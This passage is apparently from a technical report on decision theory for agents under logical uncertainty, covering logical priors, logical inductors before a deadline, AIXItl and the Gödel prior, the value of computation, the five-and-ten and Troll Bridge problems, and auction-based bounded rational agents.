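Discovering a logical connection can be evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield describes someone who has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50 percent sure of it. A friend tells her that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, so she has learned only what her own formula implies. If there was a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong and still passed this test, her confidence should rise to $0.5/0.6$, or about 83 percent. A logically omniscient reasoner would already have known the result, so hearing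 it would not have changed their confidence.

The source of the evidence matters less in mathematics. A hint about the prize is only as reliable as the person giving it, and Ann's hints were wrong one time in five. But anyone who receives the two factors of $2^{67}-1$ can multiply them by hand and be sure that the number isn't prime, even if the sender often lies. This requires a proof that is quick to check. Nobody knows of one for the $10^{100}$th digit of π, so Ann would have to trust whoever claimed to have computed it.

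An agent can also get logical evidence about an action without trying it. A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI following a particular policy because AIXI can find out what happens when it deviates only by deviating. Ann, however, can calculate the digits of π before she opens either door, and they are the same whichever one she opens. If the calculation shows that the right-hand door is fatal, she has learned this without opening it.

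Calculating still takes time, and an agent that must act soon has to choose which calculations to run. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this problem open, since their algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences without prioritizing the ones that matter for a decision. Most practical problems also involve uncertainty about both empirical facts and the results of calculations. Demski describes someone who knows the equation that governs an object's motion but can't solve it without pen and paper, and so has to expect a range of plausible paths. Either measuring the object's starting position more precisely or doing the calculation would narrow that range.

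### A correct prior that the agent can't compute

In the online discussion of Leike and Hutter's theorem, the critic of a supervised learning phase hoped to find the right prior and give it to the agent. The proposer replied that this wouldn't be enough, because even with a formula for the correct prior, the agent would at first act on the correct prior convolved with "some kind of 'logical uncertainty kernel'". Convolution is a form of averaging, like blurring a photograph by replacing each point with an average of the points around it.

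For example, suppose the correct prior gives "left pays" a probability of 0.9 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is 0, and 0.1 if it is 1. This formula is exact and fits in one sentence, but an agent that can't compute the digit and considers both values equally likely will act on a probability of $0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1=0.5$. If the digit is 0, the agent may well open the right door, which is worth 0.1 under the correct prior, instead of the left door, which is worth 0.9. The two priors differ by $d=0.4$, so the loss of 0.8 is the largest that the earlier bound of $2d$ allows.

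The proposer concluded that the agent would still need a learning phase, and had earlier suggested a stage in which it learns only mathematics and gets no external inputs. The critic doubted this, because humans learn mathematics while observing the world, and an agent that couldn't do both would seem to have a design fault that should be fixed. The proposer wasn't sure that blocking the inputs was necessary, but pointed out that an AI able to modify itself could irreversibly damage itself.

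Neither of them defined the kernel, so we can't tell from the remark how large the blur would be. Its size depends on how hard the correct prior is to compute. A prior that lists a probability for each of two doors has no blur, but a universal prior is uncomputable, so some blur remains however long the agent calculates.

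## Optimal actions under an arbitrary logical prior

While an agent is still computing, it has to act on its probabilities for the facts it hasn't computed. Ann's choice of door depended on her probability $p$ for a digit of π, and each door was optimal for some $p$. Similarly, in much larger problems, an agent with a deadline can usually rationalize any action it hasn't ruled out if it is free to choose its logical prior, however precise its objective is.

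### Four premises

The argument relies on four premises:

1. When the deadline arrives, the agent has not worked out how good every action is by its own objective.
2. Its logical prior must agree with everything it has settled by then, and is otherwise free.
3. The agent can't show that some alternative to the action in question, or a random mixture of alternatives, is at least as good however the open facts turn out, and sometimes better.
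4. The agent can't postpone its choice.

In large problems, agents usually can't finish the relevant computation. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, mention route planning, two-player games and the security of cryptographic methods as cases where even an agent with a perfect model of the world may be unable to find the best choice. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that has to cut its decision tree short and substitutes its own evaluation for the consequences it hasn't reached, as recent chess programs do. The rules of chess determine the result of best play from every position, but not what number a program should assign to a position before it has worked out that result. In noughts and crosses, a computer can search the whole tree, so the objective alone determines which moves are best.

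The freedom in choosing a logical prior is harder to defend. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) calls an agent reasonable, roughly, if it never gives probability zero to a possibility it has been unable to falsify. Like the positive-probability constraint on logical priors, this condition forbids certainty about open questions but allows any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Many people would want a stricter condition, and two attempts at one appear below.

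Without a deadline, Ann could compute the digit and then open the correct door. This plan is worth 1 whatever the digit is, so it dominates opening either door immediately, but she can't carry it out within her hour. If an agent can give up some utility for more time, waiting and computing becomes another available action, and its value depends on what the agent expects the computation to show.

### Truth assignments in place of worlds

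The finite complete class theorem applies to such a problem once truth assignments replace worlds. We take finitely many sentences, such as "action 4 is worth 1", that together determine the value of every available action. Let $\Omega$ be the set of truth assignments to these sentences that don't conflict with anything the agent has computed or proved. This excludes any assignment that gives one action two different values. Let $U(a,\omega)$ be the value of action $a$ under assignment $\omega$.

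The theorem needs a finite table of numbers and an agent that may randomize. Its hyperplane proof makes no use of the idea that the columns of the table describe worlds that could exist. So if nothing dominates an action $a^*$ across $\Omega$, there is a prior $w$ over these assignments with

$$\sum_{\omega\in\Omega} w(\omega)\,U(a^*,\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega\in\Omega} w(\omega)\,U(a,\omega)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

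This logical prior agrees with everything the agent has settled. There are finitely many actions, so all the weights can be positive. The prior can therefore be reasonable in the sense of *On Learning to Prove*. Thus every action that is undominated across the unrefuted assignments is optimal under some permitted logical prior.

This report derives the argument from the finite theorem. None of the works discussed so far states it, though several come close. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes the "impossible worlds" approach, in which an agent may treat some worlds where a tautology is false as possible. According to Benson-Tilsen, limited computing power forces an agent to care about logically inconsistent worlds. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) considers agents who don't know all the implications of what they know. He shows that, under very weak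 conditions, their preferences can be represented as expected utility, with the states of the world also derived from the preferences. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) find that a wide range of behaviour in experiments is consistent with people failing to see what follows from what. These results make it less surprising that ignorance of logic can rationalize so much behaviour.

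Demski questioned whether the complete class theorem makes sense in a logical setting that may include self-referential sentences, and an example from Oesterheld and colleagues justifies the doubt. An agent that doesn't randomize can take 1/2 for certain, or it can take an offer that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If we treat "the program takes the 1/2" and "the program takes the offer" as two worlds, the certain payment is worth 1/2 in both, while the offer is worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so neither option dominates. A prior that gives the first world a probability of 0.9 makes the offer optimal, but an agent with this prior then takes the offer, gets nothing, and proves its own prediction wrong. If the probability is 0.1, the agent takes the certain payment and is again wrong about itself. The transfer from worlds to truth assignments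 is therefore safe only for facts that don't depend on the agent's choice, such as the digits of π.

A computer without a source of physical randomness may randomize using pseudorandom numbers. These are the outputs of a known program, so their values are also a logical question, and an agent that treats them as fair coin tosses has already adopted part of a logical prior.

### Eight actions and a budget for three bits

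Suppose an agent can take one of eight actions. Action $i$ is worth $b_i$, a bit that a known program outputs after a long computation. The agent wants to maximize value and has time to run three of the eight programs before it must act. At the start, $2^8=256$ truth assignments are possible, and after three computations 32 remain possible.

Suppose the agent runs the first three programs and all of them output 0. Actions 1, 2 and 3 are now worth 0 under all 32 assignments to the five open bits, while action 4 is worth 1 under half of them, so the agent has ruled out three actions. A suitable prior can make any of the other five uniquely optimal. For action 6, one such prior makes the open bits independent, where $b_6$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and each of the other four is 1 with probability 0.1. Action 6 is then worth 0.9, and actions 4, 5, 7 and 8 are worth 0.1 each. The prior has full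 support, since even its least probable assignment has probability one in 100,000. Someone who knew the agent's objective, all eight programs and the three results could predict only that the agent won't take action 1, 2 or 3.

If the second program had output 1, the prior would hardly matter. Action 2 would be worth 1 under every remaining assignment, and no action can be worth more. Action 6 would be worth the probability that $b_6=1$, so it would tie with action 2 only if the agent were certain that $b_6=1$ without having computed it. If the other two programs had output 0, every full-support prior would make action 2 the only optimal action, even though five bits would still be unknown.

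How often the logical prior determines the action depends on how many programs the agent can run and what share of the actions are worth 1. If the bits behave like fair coin tosses, three programs all output 0 in one case out of eight. The agent then guesses, and it is right half the time on average whichever of the five actions its prior favours, so its average value is 15/16 under any full-support prior. But if it has a thousand actions, of which one in a hundred is worth 1, three computations find no such action in about 97 percent of cases, and the logical prior then determines which of the remaining 997 actions it takes.

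The agent can also prove relations between bits without computing the bits themselves. Suppose it finds a short proof that $b_4=1$ whenever $b_5=1$. This refutes 8 of the 32 assignments. Action 4 is at least as good as action 5 under each of the remaining 24, and better under some of them, so no full-support prior makes action 5 optimal.

Randomizing matters here for the same reason as in the complete class theorem. Suppose the agent instead proves that $b_4$ and $b_5$ differ, and someone offers it a guaranteed 0.4 as a ninth action. Tossing a fair coin to choose between actions 4 and 5 yields 0.5 on average whichever bit is 1, so no logical prior makes the guaranteed 0.4 optimal. A guaranteed 0.6 is optimal if the agent gives $b_4=1$ a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and gives none of the other open bits a probability above 0.6 of being 1.

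Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar bet to criticize Bayesian decision theory. One option pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, and the other pays 0.6. Standard theory yields only the advice to compute the digit. They think it is rational to take the 0.6 if the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, and most people would agree. But under a logical prior that gives the digit a 0.7 probability of being 1, the first option is better, and nothing the agent has computed refutes that prior.

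### Logical inductors before a deadline

The logical induction criterion is a stricter standard than agreement with proofs, but it may not exclude the 0.7 either. It requires that no efficient trader can win an unlimited amount from the agent's prices while risking only a limited one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a sequence of prices meets the criterion, a property they call closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if the price of every sentence is set to 0 on the 23rd day.

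To see why, suppose some trader exploits the altered prices. A second trader can skip the altered days and place the same orders as the first on all later days. If those orders depend on the altered prices, its program can include those prices. The skipped orders involve a finite number of shares, each worth between $0 and $1, so the two traders' total winnings differ by a bounded amount. The second trader therefore exploits the original prices.

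Suppose the agent with eight actions must choose on day 23. It can take any logical inductor and overwrite that day's prices with 90 cents for "$b_6$ is 1" and 10 cents for each of the other four open bits. The result is still a logical inductor, and it makes action 6 uniquely optimal. The result would still be a logical inductor if the agent had computed that $b_2$ is 1 and then priced that sentence at 0. So before a deadline the criterion by itself excludes no prices, which makes it weaker than requiring the prior to agree with what the agent has settled. The same holds for an agent that acts every day for a million days and then stops.

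A designer could answer that she will run a particular algorithm and not change its prices. But the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct also allows arbitrary choices. On day $n$, its combined trader includes only the first $n$ traders on a list, which may be in any computable order. Suppose the first trader on the list waits until day 23 and then buys shares in "$b_6$ is 1" at any price below 90 cents. The next four wait until the same day and then sell shares in the other open bits at any price above 10 cents, and the 18 after them never trade. The algorithm must set prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing under any unrefuted assignment, so on day 23 it must price $b_6$ at about 90 cents or more and the other four at about 10 cents or less. The order of the traders plays much the same role as the reference machine in Solomonoff's prior.

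The designer also cannot calculate how long she would have to wait for this influence to fade. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take a sentence and a margin and return a day after which the sentence's price, if the sentence is provable, stays within that margin of a dollar. If such a program existed, one could test whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other for a margin and a day, later than the day the program returned for that margin, on which the price is more than the margin below a dollar. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below a dollar, so only the second succeeds. The searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

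### Similar computations and symmetry

In practice, an agent can draw on what it has already computed. If it has computed a million binary digits of π and about half of them were 0, it has good reason to give the next digit a probability near 1/2 of being 0. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this idea back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967, and they say they would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is a 9. On this view, a sensible agent has little of the freedom that the logical prior allows in principle.

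Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities a logical inductor assigns match such frequencies in the long run. The result covers any list of sentences that a program can write down quickly and that can each be proved or disproved. Among the sentences that the inductor gives a probability near 80 percent when their turn comes, the share of true ones converges to about 80 percent, provided that there are infinitely many such sentences and the share converges at all.

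This kind of calibration has weaknesses. A reasoner can improve its record by pricing at 80 cents some sentences it knows to be true. A reasoner with sensible probabilities can also look badly calibrated. In one example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a group are true or all are false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a group of a billion true sentences, a reasoner that sets this price has a record that looks terrible.

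Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar standard directly to choices. In their theory, a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each round. The agent also estimates its own reward, and in the long run its estimates may not exceed its actual rewards on average. If the promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. It may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of those promised.

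Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take a guaranteed payment $x_t$ or bet on the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The payment always equals the promised amount, so from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 1/2 on average in the tests, so the estimate must eventually be about 1/2 or more as well. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average. It can only do this by betting when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and taking the payment when $x_t$ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

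But this too holds only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a rational agent must converge to betting 50-50 on remote binary digits of π but need not do so "out-of-the-box". Bad choices in the first million rounds don't count against the agent, because their effect on the average goes to zero. They also hold that, in practice, no theory could determine the right odds for a bet on an unproved conjecture, or the best way to spend ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

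Suppose we require sensible frequencies from the first day anyway. In the eight-action example, the agent has seen three outputs of 0. If it treats all eight programs alike and initially considers every frequency of 1s equally probable, each open bit is 1 with probability 1/5. The five open actions are then equally good, so all five are optimal. Symmetry removes the agent's reason to prefer action 6, but it doesn't help an observer predict which of the five the agent will take.

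To break the tie, the agent needs evidence that some of the programs differ. It might know that programs similar to the sixth returned 1 in 70 percent of past runs, but in only 20 percent of runs on even inputs. The sixth has an even input, so the agent could compare it with all those runs or only with the runs on even inputs. If there were just five runs on even inputs, the weight it gives them depends on how often it expects such patterns to persist, which is part of its logical prior. If there were thousands, the answer would hardly depend on the prior.

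Even incomplete evidence limits how much the agent can lose. Suppose experience with similar programs restricts each open bit's probability of being 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent can still make any of the five actions uniquely optimal by assigning 0.6 to one bit and 0.4 to the rest. But it can no longer turn down a guaranteed payoff of 0.7, and its choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best one when judged by any other prior within the same limits.

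So the reply works well for short computations that an agent repeats thousands of times. It works less well for questions such as whether an elaborate, untried plan will succeed, where the agent may have few similar cases and no second chance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly considers Bayesian reasoning a poor match for mathematical intuition unless someone restricts the domain and crafts a sensible prior. Benson-Tilsen allows that the choice of a good logical prior may depend partly on human judgement. A commenter on his post agreed, but expected a solution to exist if the prior only has to avoid being actively bad.

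### AIXItl and the Gödel prior

One could avoid logical priors altogether by letting the agent rely only on what it can prove. Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI along these lines, called AIXItl after its limits $t$ on computing time and $l$ on program length. Leike describes the algorithm as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of verified programs.
2. Go through every proof of up to $n$ symbols in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If a proof shows that a program of length at most $l$ is trustworthy, add that program to the set.
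3. At each time step, run every verified program for at most $t$ steps of computation, and take the action of the one that promises the highest value.

At every time step $k$, each program outputs an action and a promised value $v_k$. A program is trustworthy if its promised value is never too high, that is, if $v_k\le V_\xi^\pi(h)$ at every step and after every history $h$, where $\pi$ is the program's policy and $\xi$ is the universal mixture. Oesterheld and colleagues check promised values against experience, whereas AIXItl accepts them only with a proof that they are not too high.

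Leike shows that a change of reference machine can stop AIXItl from acting at all. Let $q$ be a program that lists all the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, $q$ runs forever, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does. At time step $k$, the new machine $U'$ first runs $q$ for $k$ steps. If $q$ has halted, $U'$ outputs a promised value of 2. Otherwise it behaves like the ordinary machine $U$.

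Since $q$ never halts, $U'$ and $U$ always produce the same output. But because no value can exceed 1, Peano arithmetic proves that if $q$ halts, every program on $U'$ overstates its value. A proof in Peano arithmetic that even one program doesn't overstate its value would therefore also prove that $q$ never halts, and no such proof exists. The set of verified programs stays empty for every choice of $t$, $l$ and $n$, so AIXItl has no program whose action it could take. Leike calls this the Gödel prior and notes that the construction works for any formal system that can't prove its own consistency.

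The name "Gödel prior" is a little misleading, because $U'$ and $U$ give every environment the same weight. Unlike the dogmatic prior, which changes what AIXI believes about the world, the Gödel prior changes only what AIXItl can prove. Peano arithmetic can prove that the two machines agree at any single step $k$, but not that they agree at all steps, and trustworthiness is a claim about all steps. A mathematician who was 99 percent sure that $q$ never halts would be willing to use a program whose only defect was its dependence on that fact. AIXItl can't, because it requires a proof. An agent that doesn't use a logical prior is therefore still subject to arbitrary choices, since the way someone writes the reference machine can determine whether the agent acts at all.

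Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. He proves that some program can approximate a nearly optimal version of AIXI by revising its answer until the answer stops changing. A designer can stop this program at the deadline and use its latest answer. The resulting agent always has an action to take and, unlike AIXItl, approaches AIXI when given enough computation. However, two programs that eventually reach the same answer may have different answers at the deadline, so the agent's action can still depend on an arbitrary choice of program.

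### Correcting a belief by computing

A logical belief is much safer to correct than a belief about the environment. AIXI can test a dogmatic prior only by taking the action it believes leads to hell. Suppose the agent with eight actions is 99.9 percent sure that $b_6$ is 1, and is wrong. If it has time for one more computation, it can run the sixth program and see that $b_6$ is 0 before acting. Another machine could also run the program and send it the result.

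If the agent runs all eight programs, only one truth assignment remains, and every permitted prior gives it a probability of 1. Two agents that started with opposite logical priors then agree on the value of every action. Two AIXIs with dogmatic priors for different policies, however, may each follow their policy forever and never agree about what would happen if they stopped.

Computing can correct only beliefs about what follows from the agent's assumptions. Suppose an engineer believes her bridge design will hold because she expects a long structural calculation to come out well. Running the calculation takes a week and endangers nobody, while building the bridge to find out might kill people. If the calculation comes out badly, she can change the design. But if she assumes the wrong strength for the steel, the calculation may come out well and the bridge may still fall. She has to test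 the steel to discover that error.

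## When further computation does not correct a logical prior

The engineer's calculation can reveal her mistake only if she runs it, and she might decide that it isn't worth a week's work. If an agent's calculations concern its own choices, thinking longer can even create a mistake.

### The value of a computation

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should treat computations as actions and choose among them by their expected benefit. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from running it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops computing and takes the action that currently looks best.

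Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 0.6 or an action worth $b$, a bit that a program outputs. Running the program first costs 0.05. Let $q$ be the agent's logical prior probability that $b=1$, and suppose it is below 0.6, so that without computing the agent would take the guaranteed payment. If the agent runs the program, it gets 1 when the bit is 1 and can still take the 0.6 when the bit is 0. The value of running it is

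$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times 0.6-0.6-0.05=0.4q-0.05,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 1/8. An agent with $q=0.1$ takes the 0.6 and never finds out whether the bit was 1. If $q$ is above 0.6, the agent would choose the bit without computing, and the value of checking is $0.6(1-q)-0.05$. This is negative once $q$ exceeds 11/12. So the agent checks its belief only if $q$ lies between 1/8 and 11/12, and outside that range the prior determines both the action and the decision not to check.

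Higher stakes widen the range. If the same bit matters for a thousand decisions, running the program is worthwhile for any $q$ between 1/8,000 and 11,999/12,000. But the agent may also be wrong about how long the program will run, since that is itself a logical fact. An agent that is almost certain the program won't finish before the deadline sees no reason to start it. A short trial would take little time, but because of the same belief, the agent expects even a trial to be useless.

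Choosing the best series of computations can be harder than solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls this choice intractable and describes "myopic" rules that consider only the immediate benefit. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses such a rule, in which the agent assumes it will not think again after the current step.

A myopic agent can miss computations that are useful only together. Suppose a bet pays 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, the alternative again pays 0.6, and the agent considers the bits independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bet's expected payoff is 0.5 and stays 0.5 after the agent computes either bit, so a myopic agent computes neither. Computing both would raise the agent's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, or to 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for the computation.

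The agent could instead run whichever computation it expects to yield the most information. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that information gain and the myopic value of a computation coincide when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, but not for decision losses in general. A program whose output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 provides one bit of information even if nothing depends on the output, while the program for $b$ provides only about 0.47 bits when $q=0.1$, though a large payoff may depend on it.

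These calculations average over results the agent hasn't computed, so they rely on its logical prior. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Russell and Wefald's warning that time-limited estimates can't obey the standard axioms of probability. The agent's estimate of a computation's value can therefore be wrong even by its own standards. An agent with $q=0.07$ won't run the program. If it would double that estimate on noticing some simple fact, as someone should on noticing that $2^{67}-1$ is odd, a moment's thought would have led it to run the program. But deciding whether to think for that moment is also a decision about computation, and the agent has to stop deliberating at some point.

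### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic of the sentence X: "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0." The agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. This is a simplified version of an agent that searches for proofs about the result of each action and takes the action with the best proved result.

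One would expect the agent to find no such proof, since the ten is worth 10 dollars. But given enough time, it finds one:

1. Suppose that X has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of X is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this from the agent's program.
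5. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if X has a proof, then X is true", it also proves X.
6. So X has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

An agent with a dogmatic prior falsely believes that departing from its prescribed policy leads to hell, and a single reward after departing would refute that belief. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent believes nothing false. It proves that "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", which is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and it mistakes this for information about what taking the ten would bring. This error doesn't require a threat in the prior, and an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the ten.

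Demski describes the usual repair, the "chicken rule", in *Troll Bridge*. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. If its logic is consistent, the agent then can't prove in advance that it will leave the ten, so the argument fails at step 3.

### Exploration in agents built on logical inductors

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can make the same mistake. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with noticing that choosing the action with the highest expected utility according to a logical inductor fails. The agent has to estimate its utility conditional on taking the ten, and the inductor sets this estimate through bets that are void if the agent doesn't take it.

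Suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1, and the agent faces this choice every day. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the five will yield 0.5 and taking the ten will yield 0. The other traders are too poor to move these prices, so the agent takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its bet on the five is accurate and its bet on the ten is void when the agent doesn't take the ten. It can therefore make the same bets every day, and the agent takes the five forever even though the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

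The trader keeps its money because the agent never takes the action that would expose the error. The punishing environments in a dogmatic prior keep their weight for much the same reason. In the trader's case, however, the false belief can last even though the agent could predict the consequences of both actions by reading a short program.

Suppose forced exploration makes the agent take any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below 0.01. The agent then sometimes takes the ten, and the trader loses money each time. After enough losses, the trader can no longer hold the price down, and the agent comes to take the ten in about 99 percent of rounds. Taking the five in the remaining rounds lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.005 per round, but in another problem the rare action might be disastrous.

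Exploration can also mislead the agent about what happens when it chooses deliberately. Suppose its reward is the value of the note it takes, plus 100 dollars times the probability the inductor assigned to its taking the five. If it almost always took the five, it would earn about 104 dollars per round. But when the agent explores, that probability is already fixed, so taking the ten always earns 5 dollars more than taking the five. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and earns about 11 dollars per round.

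### Troll Bridge

In Demski's "Troll Bridge", an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, whose abstract version appears in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

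In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent again looks for proofs about what each action leads to and takes the action with the highest proved utility. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses even though it has proved that crossing leads to −10.
2. Given its program, it must also have proved that crossing leads to something better.
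3. It has then proved two different utilities for an action that it takes, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
6. The agent finds it and stays where it is.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, the bridge would have held. Demski doesn't blame the agent for staying, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent. But he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. It should be unsure, and instead it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

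An agent that weighs risks can also fail to cross. Suppose it maximizes expected utility but follows a chicken rule, crossing at once if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent were certain that crossing would lead to an explosion and crossed anyway, it would have to be following the chicken rule, so the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays. It would stay even if an explosion were worth −0.000001. With that payoff, crossing would be worth about 9.9 if the agent could instead give an explosion a probability of 1 percent.

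Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason. Demski reports, without giving details, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. The extra computation then overturns a correct belief that long experience had supported. An early deadline would have prevented this, but an agent that decides to stop thinking because it foresees the proof has already found it.

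A dogmatic prior makes AIXI inactive only if someone chooses that prior, and AIXI would act differently with another one. In "Troll Bridge", by contrast, every agent that respects the proofs it finds becomes sure that crossing is bad. Demski draws the same contrast with an agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning. That agent may avoid the bridge if its prior is pessimistic, but with an optimistic prior it crosses and keeps crossing.

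One commenter found the agent's reasoning sane, because crossing would mean it had proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can do, so it should not cross. Demski replied that someone judging a chess move must work out its consequences without first assuming that only a lunatic would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move as mad when it seems mad only because she avoids it. Demski's reply seems right, but nobody in the discussion had a general method for setting that assumption aside. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the proofs that make an agent take the five.

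"Troll Bridge" requires an environment that responds to the agent's reasons, and Demski does not claim that such cases are common. The five-and-ten problem is more worrying because it requires only an agent that reasons about its own program.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid both problems by defining rewards only for actions the agent takes. Their agent keeps testing the hypotheses that predict a higher reward than its own estimate, rather than considering what an untaken action would have brought.

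They build such an agent with an auction. In each round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. To give them further chances, the agent pays every hypothesis a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity. In one version, the $i$-th hypothesis on the list receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$.

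Suppose the agent has settled on the five, worth 0.5, and all but one of the hypotheses that recommend the ten are out of money. The remaining hypothesis promises 1 but starts with nothing, so it must save more than 0.5 to win its first auction. Its allowance alone is enough by round 4 if it is second on the list, but saving that much takes about 150,000 rounds if it is fifth and about $3\times 10^{21}$ if it is tenth. After winning, it receives 1 for a bid of little more than 0.5 and can soon outbid its rival permanently.

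The order of the list therefore acts partly like a prior, but its effect eventually fades, unlike the rich trader's influence. A proof that the ten is bad doesn't change this, because a hypothesis based on the proof can promise only a low reward, and the agent still has to test the one that promises more. The same holds for the bridge as long as the troll allows the tests. If the troll punishes them, the agent has observed that crossing is bad and is right to stop.

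The tests are safe only if the agent survives them. The theory's objective is to maximize reward in the current round, regardless of effects on later rounds, so it cannot account for an action that ends all further choices.

Even in the limit, the criterion may not determine how two agents that meet it behave when they play against each other. Suppose each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Each can guarantee itself at least 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every pattern of play that gives both agents more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of agents meets the criterion and converges arbitrarily close to that pattern. One pair may learn to cooperate, while another may cooperate in only an eighth of rounds, defect in the rest and average 0.25 each. Both pairs face the same payoffs,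 so an observer who knows only the agents' objectives can't predict which pattern will emerge.

### True theorems in a misleading order

An agent that only wants accurate beliefs about mathematics can still go wrong if it learns true theorems in an unfortunate order. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proves that someone who picks which theorems to show a Bayesian can push her beliefs up and down at will without lying. He credits the simplest version of the proof mainly to Garrabrant.

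Let $P$ be a computable prior that obeys the laws of propositional logic and gives every theorem a positive probability, and let $\phi$ be an open sentence, such as "the sixth program outputs 1". The troll first finds a theorem $\psi$ with $P(\psi\mid\phi)\le\tfrac12$. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, every theorem would have a conditional probability above one half and every refutable sentence would have one below it, so a program could use $P$ to tell theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

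The troll then shows the agent the sentence "if $\phi$, then $\psi$", which is a theorem because $\psi$ is. This rules out the cases where $\phi$ is true and $\psi$ is false, but none of the cases where $\phi$ is false. The new odds are

$$\frac{P(\phi\text{ and }\psi)}{P(\text{not }\phi)}=P(\psi\mid\phi)\times\frac{P(\phi)}{P(\text{not }\phi)},$$

at most half the old ones. Ten such theorems reduce even odds to 1 to 1,024 or less. To raise the probability again, the troll uses theorems of the form "if not $\phi$, then $\psi$". Until someone settles $\phi$, the troll can keep driving the probability up and down.

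The agent's mistake would often disappear if it learned $\psi$. Suppose it considers $\phi$ and $\psi$ independent and gives each a probability of 1/2. Seeing "if $\phi$, then $\psi$" lowers the probability of $\phi$ to 1/3, and then seeing $\psi$ raises it back to 1/2. The troll therefore withholds $\psi$ and moves on to another theorem. One commenter wondered whether the probability would stay within a narrower range if the theorem prover always followed such an implication with "if not $\phi$, then $\psi$". It would in the independent case, because the two implications together prove $\psi$.

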